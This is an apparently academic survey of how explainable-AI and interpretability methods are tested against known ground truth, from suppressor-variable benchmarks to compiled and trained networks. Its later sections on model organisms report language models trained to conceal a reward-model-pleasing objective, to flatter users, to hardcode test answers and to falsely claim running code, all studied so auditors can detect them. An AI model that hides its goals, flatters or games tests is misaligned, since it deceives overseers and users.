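Even when a model has learned its task perfectly, people may disagree about what the correct explanation is. The best-known case is the suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but helps the model remove noise from another input. For example, a model that detects speech can use a microphone that picks up only traffic to subtract the traffic noise from a second microphone that records both. People may disagree about whether a correct explanation should mark the traffic microphone as important.

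*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker by 3, and the healthy level is 10 for men and 6 for women. A reading of 9 then points to disease in a woman but not in a man. A good model will therefore use the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees that sex had a large influence on the model may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

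To test explanation methods on such cases, the team generated images of 8 × 8 pixels by the formula

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η.

Here y is the label, either 1 or −1, and a is the fixed pattern of pixels that carries it. The pattern d carries a distractor, a random number ρ unrelated to the label. The last term, η, is background noise, and the λs set the strength of each part. The label pattern has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern also has two blobs, one overlapping the label's upper left blob and one alone in the upper right corner. A model can therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

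Wilming, Budding and colleagues define importance as association with the label, so the two blobs on the left are the correct answer, and any importance given to the upper right corner is a mistake. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They then measured how often an important pixel got a higher score than an unimportant one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

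At the highest signal strength, four methods scored close to 1. One was the "pattern" method, which measures how each pixel varies together with the model's output, and the other three build on similar statistics. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, stayed at about 0.6, as did methods that shuffle one pixel's values across the images and measure how much worse the model becomes. SHAP scored in between. Some methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no information about the label, than to the lower left corner, which contains information about the label and no distractor.

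Wilming and colleagues defend their definition by pointing to how people use explanations. If a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, researchers will discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. They accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model may help with debugging. But they argue that changing one feature at a time ignores the correlations between features, and so creates inputs the model would not receive in use. The model's response to those inputs may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

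Later work adds practical cases. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that the parts of a photograph that show the lighting could act as suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark, which a model may use either as a shortcut to the label, a serious fault, or only to remove noise. A high importance score for the watermark does not show how the model uses it.

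The benchmark's correct answer depends only on the data, so it would be the same for a model that used the upper right corner and one that did not. A researcher could get a perfect score by measuring how each pixel varies with the true label, without looking at the model. The winning methods do something close to this. For single images, two of them gave maps that barely resembled the image being explained but closely matched their maps for the whole dataset. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

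The definition also misses features that matter only in combination. If the label is the XOR of two random inputs, neither input alone helps predict it, so neither counts as important, even though together they determine the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this objection to all measures that consider one feature at a time. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave non-linear cases to future work.

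The dispute has more than two possible answers. In the earlier example of the two microphones, x₁ is the label plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model f = x₁ − x₂ outputs −1 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Suppose the noise is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability.

| What counts as correct | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the label | important | not important |
| Change in the output when the input is set to 0 | 2 | −3 |
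| Conditional Shapley value | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, neither input is informative alone. If x₁ is 2, the label could be 1 with noise of 1, or −1 with noise of 3. Only both inputs together reveal the label, so they share the credit. Conditional Shapley values still credit the suppressor, even though people often recommend them for learning about the data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the application, with credit risk and biological discovery as examples. Liu and colleagues apply this advice to benchmarks. They recommend values that are true to the model for explaining why a model refused a loan, and values that are true to the data for finding out which genetic features affect the response to a drug. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for any paper that uses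 Shapley values to name the version it computed.

Wilming and colleagues' benchmark is therefore most useful for testing whether users can safely read an attribution as a finding about the world, and it shows that they cannot do so with most popular methods.

### Measuring the answer on the model

Researchers can avoid the blame problem by measuring the correct answer on the trained model instead of taking it from the rule. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in *FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset of computer-generated cartoon birds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings, feet and a tail, which vary in shape and colour. Each of the 50 classes has its own combination of parts. The model receives only the pixels and has to learn to recognise the parts.

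To measure how much a part matters, the researchers draw the same bird without it, filling the gap with the background that the part had covered. The importance of part j is then

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the model's score for the class. If a bird scores 0.9 with its beak and 0.3 without it, the beak's importance is 0.6. This holds even if the model has learned the wrong rule, because g describes what the model does.

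Deleting part of an ordinary photograph creates an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, so the model's response may be unrepresentative. A drop in the score could occur because the part mattered or only because the image now has an unfamiliar hole in it. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data. Their results therefore describe models with this special training, which most models in use have not had.

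A suppressor also counts as important by this measure. In the example above, removing x₂ changes the output by 3. Wilming and colleagues similarly proved in their 2023 analysis of suppressors that deleting a suppressor increases a linear model's error whenever the suppressor is correlated with the noise in the other input. An explanation that credits the suppressor would therefore lose points on their benchmark but gain points on one built like FunnyBirds.

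### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extend this approach to other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 classes because three had differed from others only in colour.

Each time series was made by tracing the outline of a silhouette and recording the distance from each point on the outline to the centre, which gave a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. Removing a wing from the sequence meant removing it from the picture and tracing the outline again.

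Their tabular data have three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

A number in a table cannot be removed the way a wing can, so "removing" a feature here means lowering its value by one step.

The team tested nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP separately, but no kind of data suited all nine. The main score measures how much a method's distribution of importance overlaps with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

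| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |

No method did well on the silhouettes, and the ranking of methods depends on the score used. LIME overlapped least with the true importance, but it ranked first, at 0.93, on a second score that measures how well a method separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Most of the other methods scored close to 0.5, which is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP start by dividing the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. They therefore get credit on the second score for finding the bird, even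 if they choose the wrong part of it.

KernelSHAP's result on time series is so low that its scores have almost nothing in common with the true ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it fails because it treats each of the many time steps as a separate feature. They also gave it only a small set of background examples to save computing time, which may have lowered the result further.

Another cause of some of the low scores is that the measure g is itself an explanation method, which deletes one part at a time and records the change. For x₁ OR x₂ with both inputs at 1, deleting either input leaves the output at 1, so g is 0 for each. An explanation with the correct Shapley values, 0.5 each, would therefore get a lower score.

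The tabular results show how much this can matter. Lowering a feature by one small step and recording the change is almost the same as measuring the model's slope. The Gradient method reports the size of that slope, so its score of 0.98 is expected. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline of 0, so they measure the effect of the feature's whole value.

Suppose a model computes the weighted sum above exactly, and the inputs are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.5. The sum is 0.77, of which x₁ contributes 0.5 (65%). But the sine curve is almost flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step hardly changes the sum. By the benchmark's measure, x₁ has only about 1% of the total importance. An explanation that correctly divided the sum among the three features would score 0.36.

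The measure from Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in effect uses a baseline they chose, the value one step down, although they count it as an advantage that the measure needs no external one. They may be right to conclude from their results that current methods have serious limitations, but the scores do not distinguish methods that compute their own quantity badly from methods that compute a different quantity well. Separating the two would require testing each method against its own estimand, as Liu and colleagues do when they compare approximate Shapley values with exact ones.

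### Effects of concepts in text

Most of the concepts that people care about in a text, such as the gender of a CV's author, are not separate parts that a researcher can delete. For such cases, researchers use Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect. If the concept C changes from c to c′, the effect is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where X is the text and f(X) is the model's output. To explain a decision about one person, they need the individual causal concept effect:

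ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x).

Here x is the actual text, and x′ is the text that would have existed if the concept alone had been different from the start and all the noise had stayed the same. For a classifier, f gives a probability for each label. Suppose a model gives a CV probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding", and gives its counterfactual 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The individual effect is then (0.1, 0, −0.1).

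CEBaB had human editors change one aspect of a restaurant review, such as its opinion of the food, and used the resulting change in the model's output as the correct answer for explanation methods. But the edited review may differ from what the reviewer would have written after a bad meal, because they might also have been harsher about the service. CEBaB's reviews are also short, and its causal model has only four concepts.

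*LIBERTy* replaces the editors with a structural causal model that includes a language model as its last step. One of its three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, and the task is to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. The process has four steps:

1. Draw random noise and use the equations to set the nurse's gender, age, race, department and other concepts.
2. Choose a persona, which is a few facts about the nurse's life, and a template for the conversation.
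3. Give all of this to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the interview at temperature zero, a setting that removes random choices between words.
4. For the counterfactual, change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write a new interview with the same persona and template.

The equation for department, for example, is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

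rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race is 0 for African Americans. In one interview, James, an African American nurse, works in psychiatry, which is department 2. With noise of 0.8, for instance, the equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2. If the nurse is a woman and the noise stays at 0.8, the result is 1.2. This rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. The counterfactual nurse therefore works in intensive care, and the new interview describes that job. A person asked to change only James's gender would probably have left the department alone.

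Temperature zero is essential because, with random word choices, GPT-4o might write a completely different story the second time, and some of the change in the classifier's output would come from the new story. But without randomness the texts become repetitive, so the researchers added the personas and templates for variety.

The other two datasets are posts from a medical forum, where the task is to identify the disease, and personal statements from job applicants, where the task is to rate the candidate. Each dataset has at least eight concepts and between about 900 and 1,300 pairs of texts. Thirteen human annotators checked some of the texts and found 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the personal statements. When a text does not clearly express a concept, a classifier has little to respond to, so the concept's measured effect will be too small.

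### How the methods did on LIBERTy

The researchers explained the outputs of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated data, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, without further training. They compared eight explanation methods from four families:

- **Generated counterfactuals:** a language model, here Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrites the text with the concept changed.
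- **Matching:** a program searches existing texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new value of the concept. The five matching methods differ in how they measure similarity.
- **Concept erasure:** a program removes information about the concept from the explained model's internal activations.
- **Concept attribution:** ConceptShap gives each concept a Shapley-based score for the whole dataset.

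LIBERTy has two scores for explanations of single predictions. Error distance measures how far the explanation's estimate is from the individual causal concept effect, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness checks whether, for each label, the explanation correctly orders the effects of two changes, such as a different gender and a different education. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a random order is right about half the time.

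| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, similarity from a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted value of each concept | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, similarity from an untrained version of the first model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
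| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

"Untrained" here means that the model had been trained on general text but not on the task. ConceptShap is missing because it does not explain single predictions.

The winning method's error varied widely between the models it explained, which its average doesn't show. The method measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels. It did best when the explained model was also a trained DeBERTa, with an error distance of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Part of its success may come from a close resemblance between the matching model and the explained model.

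*LIBERTy* also shows the blame problem directly, by comparing how strongly each model responded to a concept with the size of that concept's effect in the equations. In the nurse data, the true effect of age was 1.15 on the paper's scale. Qwen's response was 1.05, DeBERTa's was 0.76 and T5's was 0.51, although all three had trained on data that followed the equations. A faithful explanation of T5 would therefore give age less than half the effect it has in the equations. *LIBERTy* would mark this explanation as correct, because it compares explanations with the model's own responses.

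### Why the ranking reversed

In 2023, Gat and colleagues found that generated counterfactuals explained models best on the CEBaB benchmark, ahead of matching. On the LIBERTy benchmark, the same general approach ranked near the bottom, below all five matching methods.

LIBERTy attributes this to how the two benchmarks obtain their correct answers. CEBaB's human editors changed as little of each review as possible, and a language model asked for a counterfactual does much the same. A high score on CEBaB may therefore show mainly that language models edit like people. In LIBERTy, changing a nurse's gender can also change the nurse's department, and Gemini does not have the equations that determine this. Matching has an advantage because its texts come from those equations, so if women in the data are more likely to work in certain departments, the matched texts will tend to reflect that.

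This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. LIBERTy's texts are also much longer than CEBaB's and involve more concepts, and either difference could make good editing harder. In a side experiment on the job applications, one of four versions of the instructions told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed, and another told it which concepts might change as a result of the edit. The second version had a slightly lower order-faithfulness, 0.54 against 0.58, although it should have helped if the edits failed only because they left too much unchanged. Perhaps Gemini guessed wrongly about what else should change, and this did more harm than leaving the other concepts alone.

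The comparison also depends on which effect is estimated. LIBERTy uses the total effect of gender as the correct answer, including the effect of any resulting change in department, whereas editing only the gender estimates the direct effect. An explanation could correctly state that a model ignores the word "male" and still score lower because the model responds to a change in department, such as to psychiatry.

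The paper argues that its equations need not match the real world, since the aim is to explain the model and a model can be explained on any data. This holds for the outputs, which come from a real model. But if the equations for department were different, the same model could have a different "effect of gender" for the same nurse.

### From synthetic data to natural data

A poor result on synthetic data is often more informative than a good one. If a method fails to compute the quantity it is meant to compute in a small, clean example, there is little reason to trust it on a harder one. A good result shows that the method can work on data similar to the benchmark's, but real data may differ in ways that matter.

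Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments and policies have long relied on synthetic data, and their experience suggests that rankings of methods can be fragile. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*. In one case, when other researchers changed only the formula for the outcomes in a popular benchmark, making the treatment's effect linear, the ranking of the methods changed significantly. Designers can include only the complications they know about, and Poinsot and colleagues also warn that researchers often design benchmarks to test their own methods, with data that satisfy every assumption those methods make.

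They still consider synthetic experiments essential, because no real dataset contains the counterfactual outcomes. They propose testing methods on many generated datasets, including some that break the methods' assumptions. Wilming and colleagues similarly recommend simulating data that resemble the intended application, since nobody knows how common suppressors are in a given field.

LIBERTy gives a company that wants to explain its CV-screening model a reason to try matching first. But the company does not have the equations behind its applicants' CVs, and it may have few CVs from women who resemble a particular man in other respects. It would also have to decide whether it wants the direct or the total effect of gender before it could tell whether the benchmark tested that effect.

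## Models built with a known mechanism

When researchers design only the training data, the model may learn something other than the rule they had in mind. They can avoid this by building the answer into the model itself. They can write a network's weights directly, train a network to use a chosen set of components, or train a language model to have a hidden behaviour that investigators then try to find. The third kind of model is the closest to those in real use, but its builders know the least about how it works inside.

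### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately.

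One example program computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. Mark each token 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not.
2. For each token, select that token and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the marks of the selected tokens.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns step 1 into an MLP, and steps 2 and 3 into an attention layer. Its networks always start with attention and end with an MLP, so it also adds an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, neither of which does anything. The compiled network represents each token with 14 numbers, of which twelve describe the input, one stores the mark and one stores the fraction.

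A method that searches for circuits has recovered this mechanism if it keeps the two middle layers and discards the other two. A fuller explanation would add that the MLP marks the x's and the attention layer averages the marks.

Knowing the mechanism can also expose subtler mistakes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect x's from the activations after the first attention layer. The probe will succeed, because the input numbers already identify each token. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that this layer marks the x's, because the layer does nothing.

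Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own place, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping ways. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training them to use fewer numbers per token. A compressed network for sorting was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original had a separate entry for each position a token could move to, and the compressed network seemed to use a single number instead. The compiled program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though the training had rewarded matching the original at each layer.

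### Training a network to use a given circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers, each trained to use a known circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. The other uses a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name.

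The training relies on interchange interventions. The researchers run the network on a base input b, but overwrite one component with the value it had on a source input s. They do the same to the intended algorithm and train the network to give the same output:

Σ Loss( H(b, s, V), L(b, s, Π(V)) ).

Here H is the algorithm's output when its step V takes the value it had on s. L is the network's output when the components assigned to that step, Π(V), take the values they had on s. The sum runs over pairs of inputs.

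This loss makes the intended components matter, but it doesn't stop the others from mattering too. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x.

The network outputs A + B − C, but only A is supposed to be in the circuit. When the input b is 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If A instead takes the value it has for another input, s = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also what the algorithm gives for 4. The network passes every test of this kind, even though B and C also affect the output. For example, if only B takes its value from s, the output rises from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

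Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which overwrites components outside the circuit and penalises any change from the correct answer:

Σ Loss( y_b, L(b, s, U) ),

where U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for b. In the example, overwriting B should leave the output at 5, so training would push the network to stop using it. A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. For the 16 main models, training continued until the network passed all the interchange tests on held-out data, both for components in the circuit and for those outside it.

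Networks trained without the second loss often had components outside the circuit that strongly affected the output. In networks trained with it, components outside the circuit had little effect when the researchers replaced their values with averages or with values from other inputs. Setting them to zero did sometimes change the output, because the training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

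Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods of finding circuits on the 16 main models. Each method ranked the network's connections and was scored on how often it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and one of these three, subnetwork probing. The remaining method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good, but a test on 16 models may have missed a difference.

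The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers built the networks. ACDC intervenes on the network, whereas the three methods that did worse use gradients, which measure how much the output responds to very small changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had kept training until the networks passed every test. The training also removes much of the kind of redundancy that allowed one small XOR network to contain 85 valid circuits, so success on these networks doesn't show that a method can cope with many valid circuits.

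### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can't yet compile a full language model from a program, but they can train an existing one to have a particular behaviour, then ask investigators who haven't been told the behaviour to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting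 which features were active.

This exercise showed that investigators could find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. The teams also can't repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

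The team trained models to show each behaviour, separately using conversations that demonstrate it and invented documents that describe it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, and the stricter one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After each investigation, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations of each model in each set-up.

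| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three tools, without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
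| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Automatic prompts" means that another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent did not have to write its own.

The five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The training method also strongly affected how hard the models were to investigate. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

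### When the investigator misses the evidence

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent sometimes doesn't use the tool it is given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without automatic prompts, the agent never tried it. A tool can also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with no extra tool.

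Finally, the agent may see the evidence but fail to work out what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

The sparse autoencoder helped in other cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of runs, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation.

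A success rate therefore measures a tool and an investigator together, which creates another version of the blame problem. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as what the tool can do, though they suggest this may change as agents become more capable.

### Knowing the rule but not the mechanism

Even a perfect score on AuditBench would show only that the investigator had correctly identified the model's behaviour. If the builders trained a model to flatter people, they know that it does so, but they don't know which components produce the flattery. A sparse autoencoder feature that leads the investigator to the right answer may cause the behaviour or may only be active at the same time.

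In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted a more specific mechanism, a decision tree, in each of 720 models. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, and its tree uses between one and four of them. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based only on the car's year and colour. The researchers therefore know which inputs should matter and how. They kept only models that followed the planted tree more than 95% of the time.

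A third of the models were trained to explain the real rule, a third to explain a false one, and a third to give no explanation. This control matters because a tool may seem to reveal something about a model's internals when asking the model would have worked as well.

The investigator, again a language model, saw ten decisions and the output of one tool. It proposed a rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

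| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model answered truthfully, asking it directly worked best. When it did not, only the two gradient-based methods, relevance patching and plain gradients, helped. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, made almost no difference.

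Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that some of the tools gave each fact in the car models. Relevance patching showed which facts affected the decision, giving very different scores to facts in the rule and facts outside it. The logit lens reflected the content of the model's input, and its scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, such as colour or brand, whether or not the model used it.

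Pando can test claims about which inputs a model relies on, but not claims about circuits, because Zhong and colleagues do not know how the networks carry out their rules and do not claim that the networks contain decision trees. Tracr and InterpBench provide answers about internal components, but only for tiny networks that perform one task.

### What else the training changes

Planting a behaviour through narrow finetuning can leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such finetuning. They averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translated the result into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty". An agent with access to these differences was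 more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting caused by training examples that all share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. A behaviour that emerges gradually from varied training might leave no such trace. Investigators of a real model may also have no earlier version to compare it with.

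Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. One of the tools they tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. It pointed to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had picked up the behaviour by imitating a directly trained model's answers.

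Which training method made behaviours easiest to detect also varied with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably make behaviours harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. A tool's score on models trained in one way is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on models trained in another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar tests, says it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

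The builders may also be wrong about what they have built. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) started with smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B and kept seven, chosen by how clearly they showed their documented behaviours compared with the original Qwen3-14B. If a model barely has the behaviour, an investigator who reports finding nothing is close to the truth but gets no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent may also find a real problem and fail because it was not the planted one.

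### Whether failing an easy test is decisive

Researchers who build these models admit that the models are artificial. They usually argue that a method that fails on an easy case with a known answer should not be trusted on a hard case without one. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that cannot find the circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real auditing, and Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar".

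The argument is sound if the built model is easier in every respect that matters to the method, but a simpler model can still lack something the method needs. InterpBench's tiny gradients are one example. Gupta and colleagues also chose not to test sparse autoencoders, because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much. Pando's sparse autoencoders came from a public collection made for the original Gemma 2 model, so they may have had no features for rules that the models learned later.

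Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models that gave no explanations. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues replanted the same rules with a gentler training method, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most, so some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando may be due to this damage.

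Damage does not always make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to be biased by a patient's race, gender or age. A tool related to the logit lens uncovered more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences.

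How much a failure counts against a method depends on why people expected it to work. If the reasoning behind the method applies to any network, a single clear failure refutes that reasoning, even if the network is unusual. For example, a method that claims to identify the layers that affect the output should not include a Tracr layer that does nothing. Failure on an unusual network is weaker evidence against a method that relies on patterns typical of ordinary training.

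A method's failure is also easier to interpret when another method shows that the model contained the relevant information. In Pando, relevance patching recovered information about the rule from the same networks on which the logit lens failed. Without such a comparison, a failure could mean that the model was damaged, that the behaviour was barely present or that the investigator misread the evidence.

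Success on planted behaviours is limited evidence for a method, because it may only be detecting traces of the planting. One check is to try the method on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that trains a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more easily. After the method succeeded on planted behaviours, they tested it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely reports having run code. Other researchers had run a large search that found prompts triggering these false reports, but none that made the model produce angry outbursts or recommend hard drugs.

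When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, the model pretended 64% as much as when they trained all of them. For anger and drugs, the figure was zero. The method therefore worked on at least one behaviour that nobody had planted. But the ground truth is less certain here, because finding no angry replies does not prove that the model would never give one.

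## Testing whether people can predict the model

A simulatability experiment measures whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. Researchers can check the predictions by running the model, so they do not need to know the correct explanation and can test ordinary trained models as well as models with a planted mechanism. People made the predictions in the experiments below, unlike in Pando, where a language model made them.

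### How the experiment works

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

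1. The student studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output.
2. The student predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The gain is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2.

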